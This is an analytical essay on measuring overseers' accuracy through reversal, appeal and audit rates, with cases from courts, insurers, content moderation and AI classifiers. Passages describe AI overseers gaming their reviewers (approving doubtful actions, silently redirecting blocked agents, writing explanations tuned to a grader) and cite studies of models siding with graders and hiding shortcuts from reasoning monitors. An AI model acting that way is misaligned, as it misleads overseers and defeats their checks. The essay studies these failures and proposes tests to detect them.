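Making overseers more alike does not necessarily make them better. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that measured both similarity and quality among examiners who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The researchers built a tool to help examiners question workers and employers when it is unclear why someone left a job. One language model suggests topics to ask about, and another drafts the questions, which the examiner can edit.

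Eight examiners worked on 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. They used the tool in some weeks and not in others, in random order. Each claim went to four examiners, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts, which six senior staff and quality reviewers compared in pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

| First draft compared with second | Result | Comparisons |
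|---|---|---|
| Model alone, original questions | Reviewers preferred the model 54% to 31% | 90 |
| Examiner without the tool, original questions | Reviewers preferred the new draft 56% to 26% | 105 |
| Examiner with the tool, examiner without it | No clear difference | 750 |
| Examiner with the tool, model alone | Reviewers preferred the examiner's version | 202 |

The original questions are the ones examiners sent when the claims were new. A company that compared the model only with those might have concluded that it improved quality, though the evidence for that was fairly weak (*p* = 0.1). But the examiners in the trial also wrote better questions than the originals when they had no help. They may have been better than average, had more time or taken more care because they knew someone was watching. Comparison with the control group separates these influences from the effect of the tool.

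All eight examiners called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time. The measured saving averaged four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. When examiners followed up, the tool increased the average number of questions from 3.8 to 4.3, without a detectable improvement in quality.

The tool may still have made the examiners more alike. Two of them reported that it often suggested topics they would otherwise have missed, and reviewers clearly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool to those they wrote without it. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. This result depends on only two people, whom the researchers identified from the examiners' survey answers. The tool might help weaker examiners, and that possibility is worth testing on a larger group.

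If the result holds up, the smaller gap reflects better work. In Fischman's imaginary court, by contrast, replacing every judge with a copy of the strictest one removed the gap but increased the error. A tool would have the same effect if all the examiners accepted its faulty drafts.

The trial also stopped before the examiners decided any claims. A reviewer's preference for one draft over another does not show how many people would have received the right result, although better questions should lead to better decisions.

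### How many random checks are enough

Two examiners are too few to support a firm conclusion, and an auditor can make the same mistake with decisions. If a share *e* of approvals is wrong and the reviewer catches every error, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

After *n* checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on *e* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is

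1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

If reviewers find no errors in 300 checks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. An overseer that wrongly approves one action in 1,000 would still pass this test 74% of the time.

| Random checks | Upper limit on *e* if none finds an error | Chance of finding no error when 1 in 1,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% |
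| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

An error rate of one in 1,000 could be harmless for spelling corrections and disastrous for commands that delete databases. A system that approves 100,000 actions a day would make 100 mistakes a day at that rate.

The limits are also too low if the reviewer misses errors. A reviewer who catches half of them finds errors at a rate of *e*/2, so the upper limit on *e* after 300 clean checks would be about 2%. If the reviewer caught one in six, the limit would be about 6%.

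Comparing individual overseers takes many more checks than estimating their average error rate. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed roughly 3,400 drafts in fiscal year 2022, or about 38 for each of 90 judges. In a sample that size, a judge with an 8% error rate would have about three errors on average, and a judge with a 16% error rate would still have about a 12% chance of three or fewer.

Auditors can find more errors with the same number of checks by sampling risky decisions more heavily. In the earlier table, 34 of the Claude Code classifier's 9,795 approvals were false approvals. An auditor who checked 300 approvals at random would miss all 34 about 35% of the time. Suppose 30 of the 34 were among 1,000 deletions and network requests. If the auditor checked 200 of those and 100 of the other 8,795 approvals, the chance of missing all 34 would fall to about 0.1%.

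To estimate the total number of errors, the auditor multiplies the errors found in each group by the number of approvals that each check represents. An error found among the deletions and network requests counts as 5, while one found among the other approvals counts as about 88, even though that group contains only four errors. Sampling deletions and network requests more heavily makes it much easier to discover that the classifier approves dangerous actions, but the auditor still needs to check many more of the other approvals to find out how often those are dangerous.

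## Judges ranked, disciplined or caught by their statistics

### A judge who approved almost everyone

In 2010 David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in Huntington, West Virginia, approved 1,280 of 1,284 claims. The next year the Social Security Administration reviewed a random sample of 128 of his decisions, and only one involved a hearing longer than five minutes, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Systemic Waste and Abuse at the Social Security Administration* (2014).

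His figures had been extreme for years. From 2005 until he retired in 2011, he approved nearly 99% of claims, while the average for all judges between 2005 and 2013 was 65.8%. At the average rate he would have denied about 439 claims in 2010 instead of four. He also decided more than twice as many cases as a typical judge.

According to the Justice Department's *Former Social Security Administrative Law Judge Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*, Daugherty later admitted that starting in 2004, he looked for pending cases in which Eric Conn, a Kentucky lawyer, represented the claimant, and reassigned them to himself. He told Conn which cases he would decide the following month and asked for medical documents showing either a physical or a mental disability. He then approved every one of these cases, sometimes without a hearing. Conn paid him about $8,000 a month in cash until around April 2011,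 for a total of more than $609,000 for about 3,149 cases. The approvals committed the government to over $550 million in lifetime benefits.

The scheme ran for about seven years, though anyone at the agency could have looked up Daugherty's approval rate. His colleagues had complained for decades that he broke attendance rules, held "sham hearings" and colluded with claimants' representatives. But the agency had little reason to question a judge who cleared so much of its long backlog. The House Oversight Committee found that the agency had not checked the quality of decisions by judges with high approval rates or very large caseloads.

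The approval rate was a good reason to investigate, but it could not show what was wrong. Two other judges, Charles Bridges and Harry Taylor, approved 95% and 94% of their cases. Internal reviewers found that the evidence did not support 60% of a sample of Bridges's decisions, and that most of Taylor's conflicted with the medical experts' assessments. The committee's findings about these two judges concern poor work, not bribes. The committee picked them as examples, so their cases don't show how often a very high approval rate means careless decisions.

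Even within Daugherty's own caseload, approval rates would not have revealed the bribes. Conn's clients made up roughly 450 cases a year, about a third of Daugherty's 2010 total. Daugherty denied only four claims in all, so he must have approved at least 99% of the other claimants too.

The share of Conn's cases that went to one judge was a better clue. Social Security assigns most cases in rotation, so in an office with nine judges, each should get about a ninth of any lawyer's cases. Neither leniency nor chance would explain one judge getting several times that share. A company could likewise check whether one agent's requests keep going to the same human reviewer.

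Prosecutors proved the case with the payments and the reassigned files. Conn pleaded guilty to stealing government money and paying illegal gratuities, and a jury convicted a psychologist, Alfred Bradley Adkins, of fraud and making false statements. Daugherty pleaded guilty in 2017 to two counts of receiving illegal gratuities. The court sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to repay over $93 million.

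None of this established which claimants were disabled. By August 2017, about 700 of Conn's former clients had their benefits back and about 800 had lost them, according to FedSmith (2017). If those later decisions were right, nearly half of this group had qualified all along. A judge who approves every claim decides correctly for the people who qualify, whatever his motive.

Congress has kept asking about outlier judges. In 2024 it encouraged the SSA Office of the Inspector General to update a 2017 report on approval rates, which led to the comparison of the 12 most generous and 12 strictest judges.

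### Targets for individual judges

The immigration courts went further than Social Security and wrote reversal rates and speed into judges' job requirements. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the announcement to March 30, 2018, and the start of the new targets to October 1 of that year. The performance plan from EOIR, the Executive Office for Immigration Review, graded judges as follows:

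| | Satisfactory | Needs improvement | Unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases completed per year | At least 700 | More than 560 but under 700 | Under 560 |
| Remand rate | Under 15% | 15% to 20% | Over 20% |

The remand rate included cases sent back by the Board of Immigration Appeals and by the federal courts of appeals. To be rated satisfactory, a judge also had to meet at least half of the applicable timing benchmarks, such as finishing 95% of merits hearings on the first scheduled date. The plan had no target for grant rates.

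Judges' results varied widely in fiscal year 2019, the first year of the targets. According to the National Association of Immigration Judges (NAIJ), then the judges' union, 37% completed at least 700 cases and 43% completed 560 or fewer. The union had expected a wide spread because judges handle very different types of cases. The remand target was easier to meet, and 83% of judges had remand rates below 15%.

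The plan set no minimum number of appeals. A judge with 25 appeals and a true remand rate of 12% would exceed the 15% ceiling by chance about 35% of the time.

The two targets could also combine to cause harm. A judge who wants to finish more cases can grant shorter postponements, which leave people less time to find a lawyer and appeal. Such a judge could meet both targets the same way Judge B got a low reversal rate.

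Kim and Semet (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Political Control over Immigration Adjudication*, add that time limits nearly always hurt the immigrant, who must prove a right to stay. They quote a letter from Democrats in Congress saying that "[a]ssembly line justice is no justice at all".

EOIR introduced the individual targets when about 650,000 cases were waiting, and critics called 700 completions unrealistic. The Biden administration revoked the targets on October 19, 2021. EOIR's acting director, Sirce Owen, defended them in a September 2025 policy memorandum, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (Owen, 2025). Owen replied to the critics that 735 judges completed an average of about 958 cases each in fiscal year 2024, when they had no such target.

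That is strong evidence that 700 was possible, but it also casts doubt on how much effect the target had. The union's figures imply an average of about 652 completions in 2019, when the target was in force. The comparison is rough because the types of cases may have changed, and a completion can be either a decision after a long asylum hearing or a short order ending the proceedings.

It is also unclear whether the agency's ratings identified better judges. Owen wrote that nearly all immigration judges had received the highest rating even though their ability varied widely. GAO found that EOIR assessed its judges but had not evaluated the appraisal programme as a whole. NAIJ, the judges' union, argued in its *Overview of EOIR Discipline and Performance Protocols* that the system was neither neutral nor transparent.

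### Targets for whole courts

Owen's September memorandum did not bring back individual targets. It set nine measures for each immigration court instead, including these:

- finish 95% of cases of detained people within 60 days
- finish 95% of other removal cases within a year
- decide 95% of motions within 30 days
- finish 95% of merits hearings on the first scheduled date.

Owen said the main reason was the size of the backlog and pointed out that almost every American trial court system uses some measure of this kind. The measures are supposed to identify courts that need more staff or different management. Owen blamed the lack of individual targets on critics who had called the old ones "quotas", and wrote that the agency already monitors each judge continually.

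Critics objected mainly to the effect on hearings. In The Indiana Lawyer's *Immigration courts given ‘performance metrics’*, Jennifer Peyton, a Chicago judge whom the administration dismissed in July 2025, called the measures unachievable and cruel to judges in understaffed courts. Dallin Lykins, an immigration lawyer, said judges were already setting aside less time for hearings, and that removal cases often depend on documents that take a long time to get from abroad.

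The backlog was over 3.4 million cases in September 2025, and about 600 judges remained. At 958 cases per judge a year, they would need about six years to clear it even if no new cases arrived. But the one-year limit covers only new cases and those that return to the court, so a court could meet it by hearing those first while people in older cases wait longer. Owen wrote that the agency would track the age of existing cases and might set limits for them later.

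Measuring a whole court avoids ranking judges on a handful of appeals, but it doesn't show whether their decisions are right. Eight of the nine measures are about time, and the ninth requires complete and accurate records.

### Outliers in a group that has moved

The agency had set out its policy on judges with unusual outcomes a month earlier. In *Adjudicator Independence and Impartiality*, Owen (2025) wrote that nobody at EOIR may tell a judge how to rule, and that assessing performance simply by case outcomes is inappropriate "in a vacuum". But Owen also wrote that "statistically improbable outcome metrics" may be a sign of bias or a failure to apply the law, and may justify "close examination and potential action". Owen added that comparisons of judges' outcomes should control for sample size and the type of cases a judge hears.

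These controls are sensible, but "statistically improbable" is a weak test when judges have decided many cases. Suppose judges' true grant rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each judge has decided 700 cases. Chance would typically shift a judge's observed rate by about two points (the standard error), so about 80% of judges would be more than two standard errors from the average. The test would confirm that judges differ from the average, which is already known, but wouldn't identify who is biased.

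Comparing judges with "EOIR's overall adjudicator corps" also causes a problem if the whole group has changed. The average grant rate reported by TRAC fell from over 50% early in Joe Biden's presidency to 5.5% in June 2026. A judge who granted 40 of every 100 claims throughout would have gone from about two standard errors below the average to 15 standard errors above it. Controlling for sample size and case type does not fix this, because the judge's colleagues changed.

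Immigration judges' decisions can change even when the judges stay the same. Kim and Semet studied more than 830,000 removal cases decided between 2001 and 2019 and controlled for over a dozen other factors. They found that judges appointed under George W. Bush were 22% less likely to order removal during his presidency or Barack Obama's than during Donald Trump's first term.

A judge whose asylum grant rate holds steady while colleagues' rates fall may still be at fault, because judges must follow new precedents and one who ignores them will look lenient by comparison. Romo (2026), in *Trump effectively ended asylum*, lists an asylum ban, mass firings and new legal manoeuvres among the changes that nearly ended asylum. An outlier could therefore be disobeying the law or resisting pressure to misapply it. To find out which, an auditor would have to read a random sample of the judge's decisions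 and check them against the precedents in force at the time.

Dismissing outliers moves the average as well. Suppose a court repeatedly dismisses every judge whose grant rate is more than one and a half times the average, and replaces them with judges who grant 5% of claims. Starting with Fischman's imaginary court of seven judges, the policy works out like this:

| Round | Judges' grant rates | Average | Upper limit | Dismissed |
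|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 50%, 60% | 32.9% | 49.3% | 50%, 60% |
| 2 | 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% | 18.6% | 27.9% | 30%, 35% |
| 3 | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% | 10.7% | 16.1% | 20%, 25% |
| 4 | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10% | 5.7% | 8.6% | 10% |

The judge who grants 30% was the median of the original court but is an extreme outlier one round later. After four rounds, all seven original judges are gone, including the strictest. With a fixed limit based on the original court, the removals would have stopped after the first round.

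An AI company would run into the same problem if it kept replacing whichever overseer blocked the most actions. Each replacement would lower the average block rate and make the next most cautious overseer look like the outlier.

### Which judges lost their jobs

According to TRAC, 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, about 38% of those employed at the end of 2024. Under Biden, an average of 5% left each year. In fiscal year 2026 the administration hired 192 new judges and added 53 temporary ones.

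If the administration picked judges for dismissal by their grant rates, those it dismissed should have had higher rates than colleagues in the same court. TRAC's count does not show whether they did, because it combines dismissals with resignations and gives no grant rates for the judges who left.

Other reports are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it. *Key Trump Deportation Strategies* (Satterthwaite and Kim, 2026) argues that firings, loyalist replacements and pressure are turning the courts into an arm of deportation enforcement. *It's Nearly Impossible to Get Asylum in Chicago Immigration Court* (Fitzpatrick, Cardona-Maguigad and Chen) reports that Chicago's approval rate fell from 14.6% in 2025 to 3.3% in 2026, and that one of the court's new judges has one of its lowest approval rates. It puts the 2026 national rate at 2.1%, well below TRAC's June figure, perhaps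 because it also counts claims that ended without a grant or a denial.

Some dismissed judges and their supporters attribute the dismissals to other motives. Law360's *Ex-Immigration Judge Says Firing Part Of Biased Anti-DEI Push* reports that one former judge has sued the Justice Department, claiming it forced her out because she is Black and female and once represented immigrants. Senator Dick Durbin linked Peyton's dismissal to her willingness to let members of Congress into her courtroom.

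These motives would be hard to separate even with complete records. Judges who once represented immigrants may also grant more claims, so dismissing judges for their background could look like dismissing them for their grant rates. A researcher could compare judges in the same court who had similar grant rates before 2025 but different backgrounds, and then judges with similar backgrounds but different grant rates.

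The administration also claims the power to dismiss judges without any statistical case against them. In the August memorandum, Owen cited a Supreme Court opinion under which the president may remove officers with "different views of policy".

### Deciding with the reviewer in mind

When judges know someone will count their reversals, they may try to predict what the reviewer wants. Stobb, Miller and Kennedy (2022), in *Who Controls the Immigration Bureaucracy?*, looked for signs of this in 902,601 asylum decisions by 687 immigration judges between 1995 and 2021. They compared judges working under federal appeals courts with different shares of Democrats and Republicans.

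When Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, an applicant's predicted chance of asylum was about 16% where a quarter of the appeals judges were Democrats and 39% where three quarters were. The difference was larger when Democrats controlled both, although the article gives it as 45 percentage points in one place and 56 in another. The model accounted for the immigration judge's own ideology, the level of repression in the applicant's home country, and whether the applicant had a lawyer or was detained.

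Binding precedent seemed to matter much less. When an appeals court adopted a stricter standard for believing applicants, immigration judges' grant rates did not detectably change. Stobb and colleagues conclude that judges fear reversal and therefore respond to a general sense of what the court above them prefers. They quote a former immigration judge who said that when the appeals court reverses a decision, "then your boss is the Court of Appeals".

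But the data do not measure fear. Liberal appeals courts tend to cover liberal cities, where immigration judges, lawyers and applicants may differ from those elsewhere, and the controls Stobb and colleagues report do not include the city. Comparing the same judges before and after their appeals court's ideological majority changed would provide better evidence.

Fear of reversal would also push judges in different directions, depending on which body might reverse them. The courts of appeals review only denials, so a judge who fears them should grant more claims. But the government has been winning nearly all of the Board's published cases, which gives a judge who fears the Board good reason to grant fewer.

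An overseer can lower a reversal rate in several ways without making better decisions:

| Method | In court | In AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid decisions that people can appeal | Grant doubtful claims where only applicants can appeal | Approve doubtful actions where users contest only blocks |
| Make appeals less likely | Refuse postponements, so fewer people find a lawyer | Redirect a blocked agent without telling the user |
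| Write for the reviewer | Discuss every point on the reviewer's checklist, whether or not it affected the decision | Produce explanations that a reviewing model scores highly |
| Follow the reviewer's leanings | Decide doubtful cases as the Board or the court would | Reproduce the reviewing model's mistakes |

Writing a decision to satisfy the reviewer can be particularly effective because the overseer chooses the grounds. Since 2005, US law has let immigration judges disbelieve an applicant because of small inconsistencies, such as a wrong wedding date, that have nothing to do with the persecution. If a judge denies a claim because of such a detail, the reviewer, who never heard the testimony, has little basis for disagreeing.

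Some of this behaviour is desirable. An appeals court is supposed to influence the judges below it, and a judge who has to explain a decision may notice a mistake. Following the reviewer improves decisions if the reviewer is usually right, but even then a falling reversal rate shows only that the judge and the reviewer agree more often.

### Models trained on their reviewers' verdicts

A model overseer can't lose its job over these figures, but a company can train it on them. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scores come from the second reviewer's verdicts, training rewards any behaviour that avoids reversal, including the methods in the table.

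The model doesn't have to learn a deliberate trick for this to go wrong. In the earlier example with normally distributed suspicion scores, a false approval was nine times as harmful as a false block and the best threshold was 1. Suppose the training penalties use the right costs, but the reviewer notices every false block and only half of the false approvals. The penalties then treat a false approval as only 4.5 times as harmful, and the threshold that minimises them is

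1 + ½ × ln(9 / 4.5) ≈ 1.35

At that threshold, the overseer blocks about 743 of 1,000 harmful actions instead of 841. The reviewer would see fewer serious mistakes, but the actual harm from the overseer's errors would rise by about 9%.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training can teach a model to side with its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

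An overseer trained on reversals might likewise learn to follow its reviewer, even against the company's written policy. But the versions of o3 were not working as overseers, and the researchers created the conflict by instilling beliefs that an ordinary overseer might never form. The results also come from a single training run, and safety training might weaken the effect.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports a finding closer to the problem of writing for the reviewer. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but that did not mean the model took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

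Google's finding shows that training can make a visible fault rarer in a model's text without removing the behaviour behind it. A company that penalised an overseer for admitting doubts could get a similar result, with explanations that sound more certain and decisions that are no better. The finding doesn't show that this would happen, because the model was not reviewing anyone else's work. It also concerns the model's reasoning, while a reviewer might see only a short explanation written afterwards.

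A company can test its own overseer for both problems. To see whether the overseer's explanations are persuading the reviewer, it can withhold them in a random half of the re-reviewed cases, much as the Claude Code classifier never sees the agent's explanations. If the reviewer overturns many more decisions without the explanations, someone should check whether they contained useful facts or only sounded convincing. To test whether the overseer follows its reviewer, the company can run it twice on the same actions under the same written policy, telling it once that the reviewer is strict and once that the reviewer is lenient. Any consistent difference would come from the overseer adjusting to its reviewer.

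## Appeal and override figures from AI systems in use

Insurers, social media platforms and AI companies publish figures on how often people contest decisions that software makes or helps to make, and how often they win. These figures have many of the same weaknesses as a judge's reversal rate. Some also include the number of decisions and appeals, so an auditor can calculate the smallest number of mistakes consistent with the data.

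### Health insurers' denials

Prior authorisation requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. The most detailed American figures cover Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, the government's insurance for older and disabled people. Insurers use AI in some of these reviews, but the figures don't separate AI decisions from human ones.

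The health policy research group KFF found in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials to the insurer, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

This doesn't mean that 80.7% of all denials were wrong, because nobody re-checked the other 88.5%. If *q* is the share of denials that people appeal, *R* is the reversal rate and the reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the share of wrong denials is between

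*q* × *R* and 1 − *q* × (1 − *R*)

The lower limit holds if every unappealed denial was right, and the upper limit holds if every one was wrong. For Medicare Advantage, the limits are 9.3% and 97.8% of denials, or 0.7% and 7.5% of all requests.

Even the lower limit may be too high. KFF points out that an insurer may overturn a denial because the original request lacked a required document. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), by three Meta authors, addresses the same problem in content moderation by subtracting the share *ε* of reversals in which the first decision was not a mistake given the original evidence. The lower limit is then (1 − *ε*) × *q* × *R*. If half of the insurers' reversals followed new paperwork, the lower limit would fall to 4.6%.

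Some lawsuits have treated the reversal rate as the error rate. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, relatives of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm that predicts how much care patients need after leaving hospital had a 90% error rate, because patients won about nine in ten appeals. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Those two figures are consistent with mistakes in anywhere from 0.18% of denials to almost all of them. UnitedHealth has denied that the tool makes coverage decisions.

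A high reversal rate can even point to the wrong problem. Traditional Medicare requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, and KFF gives separate figures for three groups of them in 2022:

| Service | Share of denials appealed | Reversal rate | Reversals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Some hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
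| Some medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Medical equipment had by far the highest reversal rate among appealed denials but the smallest share of all denials overturned. Equipment denials might still be the least accurate, since people appealed so few of them. An auditor would need to review a random sample of denials from each group to find out.

Insurers differ in the same way. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, so appeals exposed mistakes in 0.8% of its denials. CVS's members appealed 19.9% of denials. KFF found no large insurer with a reversal rate below 51%, so CVS must have overturned at least 10% of its denials. CVS may have made more mistakes, or its members may have found it easier to appeal.

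### When a stricter second review raises the reversal rate

Many American insurers must now publish their reversal rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers the largest insurers' decisions on non-urgent requests in 2025. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care plans (for people on low incomes), and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace.

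Automatic independent review may explain part of the gap. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look at appeals more closely. If so, their higher reversal rate partly reflects a better second review.

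Centene's results are consistent with this. The insurer overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but 54% in the federal marketplace. Its patients and the services they requested also differed between the two markets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outside review.

The new rules do not require insurers to publish the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the lower limit from the required figures alone. An insurer that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. The drop from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 is not evidence of a trend, because KFF weighted the 2025 figures by enrolment and left out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

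### A Medicare trial that pays for denials

In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing a payment system that depends directly on overturned denials. In the trial, called WISeR, private companies in six states use AI and other software to review requests for procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. A clinician must confirm every denial.

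CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for each denial at

*M* × (1 − *D*) × 25% × *Q*

*M* is Medicare's average spending on the procedure and anything billed with it. *D* is the share of such claims that Medicare's existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. *Q* depends on the company's quality score and is 100%, 95% or 90%. If *M* is $4,000 and *D* is 10%, the company earns $900 per denial with the best quality score and $810 with the worst.

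The company earns nothing for an approval. It also earns nothing for a denial if it approves a new request for the same treatment within 120 days, or if the claim later succeeds on appeal. CMS takes back any payment it has already made for such a denial. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the separate quality score as reflecting accuracy and timeliness.

Taking back the payment is a weak deterrent when few wrong denials are overturned. If a wrong denial has a 10% chance of reversal and the payment is $900, the company earns an average of $810 from each one. To bring that expected gain to zero, CMS would have to charge the company $8,100 for every reversal, in addition to withholding the payment. This calculation leaves out the company's cost of handling repeated requests. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the trial.

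Appeals are unlikely to catch many of the mistakes. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a provider can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim, so a hospital has to risk working without pay. Sending a new request is easier, and providers can do it as often as they like. An auditor who counted only appeals would miss every denial that the company reversed after a new request.

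In early figures from Texas, the state's contractor initially approved about 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which cites the Washington Post. If both figures cover the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that were not approved at first, or 58%. The meaning of that rate depends on what counts as a denial. If the physician's review was the clinician's check required before any denial, those 22 requests were never denied, and the 58% would measure how often people overrode the first review.

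Some people also never learn that there is a decision to contest. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Zyter, the Arizona contractor, in February after hearing that it had sent no decision letters to providers or patients. Zyter said the problems were technical and that it was meeting deadlines by the end of the month. CMS also told Virtix, the Washington state contractor, that it had seen "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following the rules. Providers' complaints had helped alert CMS to the problems at Virtix, so an auditor should look at complaints as well as formal appeals.

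Other patients may never have a request to appeal. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six states relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services outside the trial did not change significantly. Denials and delays could explain part of the drop, but some doctors may have stopped making requests, and denial and reversal rates don't count requests that were never made. CMS may have wanted fewer requests, since Levin-Scherz considers these services low-value, though some patients might benefit from them.

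The trial also exempts providers from needing approval if they make at least ten requests and win approval for 90% of them. A provider whose requests deserve approval 80% of the time would have about a 38% chance of qualifying with ten requests. Exempting the providers with the strongest requests will also raise a company's denial rate, even if it decides the remaining cases as before.

### Removed posts and outside dispute bodies

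The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to contest platforms' moderation decisions. The European Commission also requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law does not define accuracy. A platform could use the share of decisions it overturns after complaints as its error rate, but an auditor would then learn nothing new by comparing that rate with the complaints. They propose that platforms set an error target in advance and use successful appeals to check whether they have missed it.

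In their example, a platform removes a million posts, aims for an error rate of at most 3% and later reverses 47,000 of the removals. By reversing them, the platform has admitted mistakes in 4.7% of removals, so it missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals did not correct real mistakes. The check works no matter who appeals, because "selection makes a bound loose; it does not reverse it". But it can only show that a platform missed its target, not that it met it. With 20,000 reversals, the platform might have met the target or missed it badly.

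The reversals counted must come from the same million removals. A platform that compares this month's reversals with this month's removals may be counting mistakes from an earlier month. The proposal is also theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test it on records from Meta or any other source.

Published totals for the EU allow only a rough estimate of how often users contest moderation decisions and how often platforms reverse them. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million decisions in two years and that platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) reports that the eight largest social media platforms recorded 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025. At that rate, those eight would make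 about 2.5 billion decisions in two years, so users probably contest less than 7% of decisions, and platforms probably reverse at most about 2%.

Comparing automated decisions with human ones is even harder. Trujillo and colleagues examined the first reports in the EU's new standard format and found problems with consistency and completeness at all eight platforms. They also cite earlier research that found X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation but labelled the corresponding decisions in the EU's public database as not fully automated. An auditor who used those labels could attribute the software's mistakes to people.

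The comparison would be unfair even if the labels were correct. If software removes obvious spam and people decide whether a post is satire or hate speech, people will probably have more of their decisions overturned even if they are better judges. A platform could compare them fairly by sending both the same random sample of posts.

Users can also take a dispute to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. It accepts complaints about posts that a platform left up as well as posts and accounts that the platform removed, so its cases can reveal both false approvals and false blocks. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which over half were eligible. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the platform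 59% of the time.

The centre's first report gave a higher figure, with more than three quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 going against the platform. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that this included cases the user won because the platform had not sent the content. Suppose the platform fails to send the content in half of all cases and the centre disagrees with it in 59% of the others. The overall reversal rate would be almost 80%, but much of it would measure how well the platform cooperates. An auditor should separate the cases decided because content was missing from those the centre reviewed.

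### Banned accounts at an AI company

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many accounts it reinstates. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, 2026). The figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that repeats Anthropic's numbers.

| Period | Bans | Appeals (share of bans) | Reversals (share of appeals) | Reversals as a share of bans |
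|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 (3.3%) | 1,500 (4.2%) | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 (5.1%) | 1,000 (2.9%) | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 (3.6%) | 1,700 (3.3%) | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 (3.5%) | 42,000 (10.6%) | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, there were nearly eight times as many bans as in the previous six months, and the reversal rate more than tripled. If Anthropic's reviewers were always right and wrongly banned users were no more likely to appeal than before, the odds that a ban was wrong rose about 3.5-fold. But the reviewers may have become more lenient, or the reasons for bans may have changed.

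Anthropic bans accounts for repeated misuse, for breaking its terms of service and for signing up from a country it does not serve. Someone banned over their location may be able to prove where they live, which is easier than proving that a conversation was innocent. More mistaken location bans could therefore raise the overall reversal rate without any change in how well Anthropic detects misuse. Separate reversal rates for each ban reason would help test whether this had happened.

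The range of possible error rates is again very wide, from 0.4% to 97% of the bans in the first half of 2026. The upper limit is implausible, since spammers and people running many fake accounts have little reason to appeal. But some wrongly banned users may give up, and users have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form.

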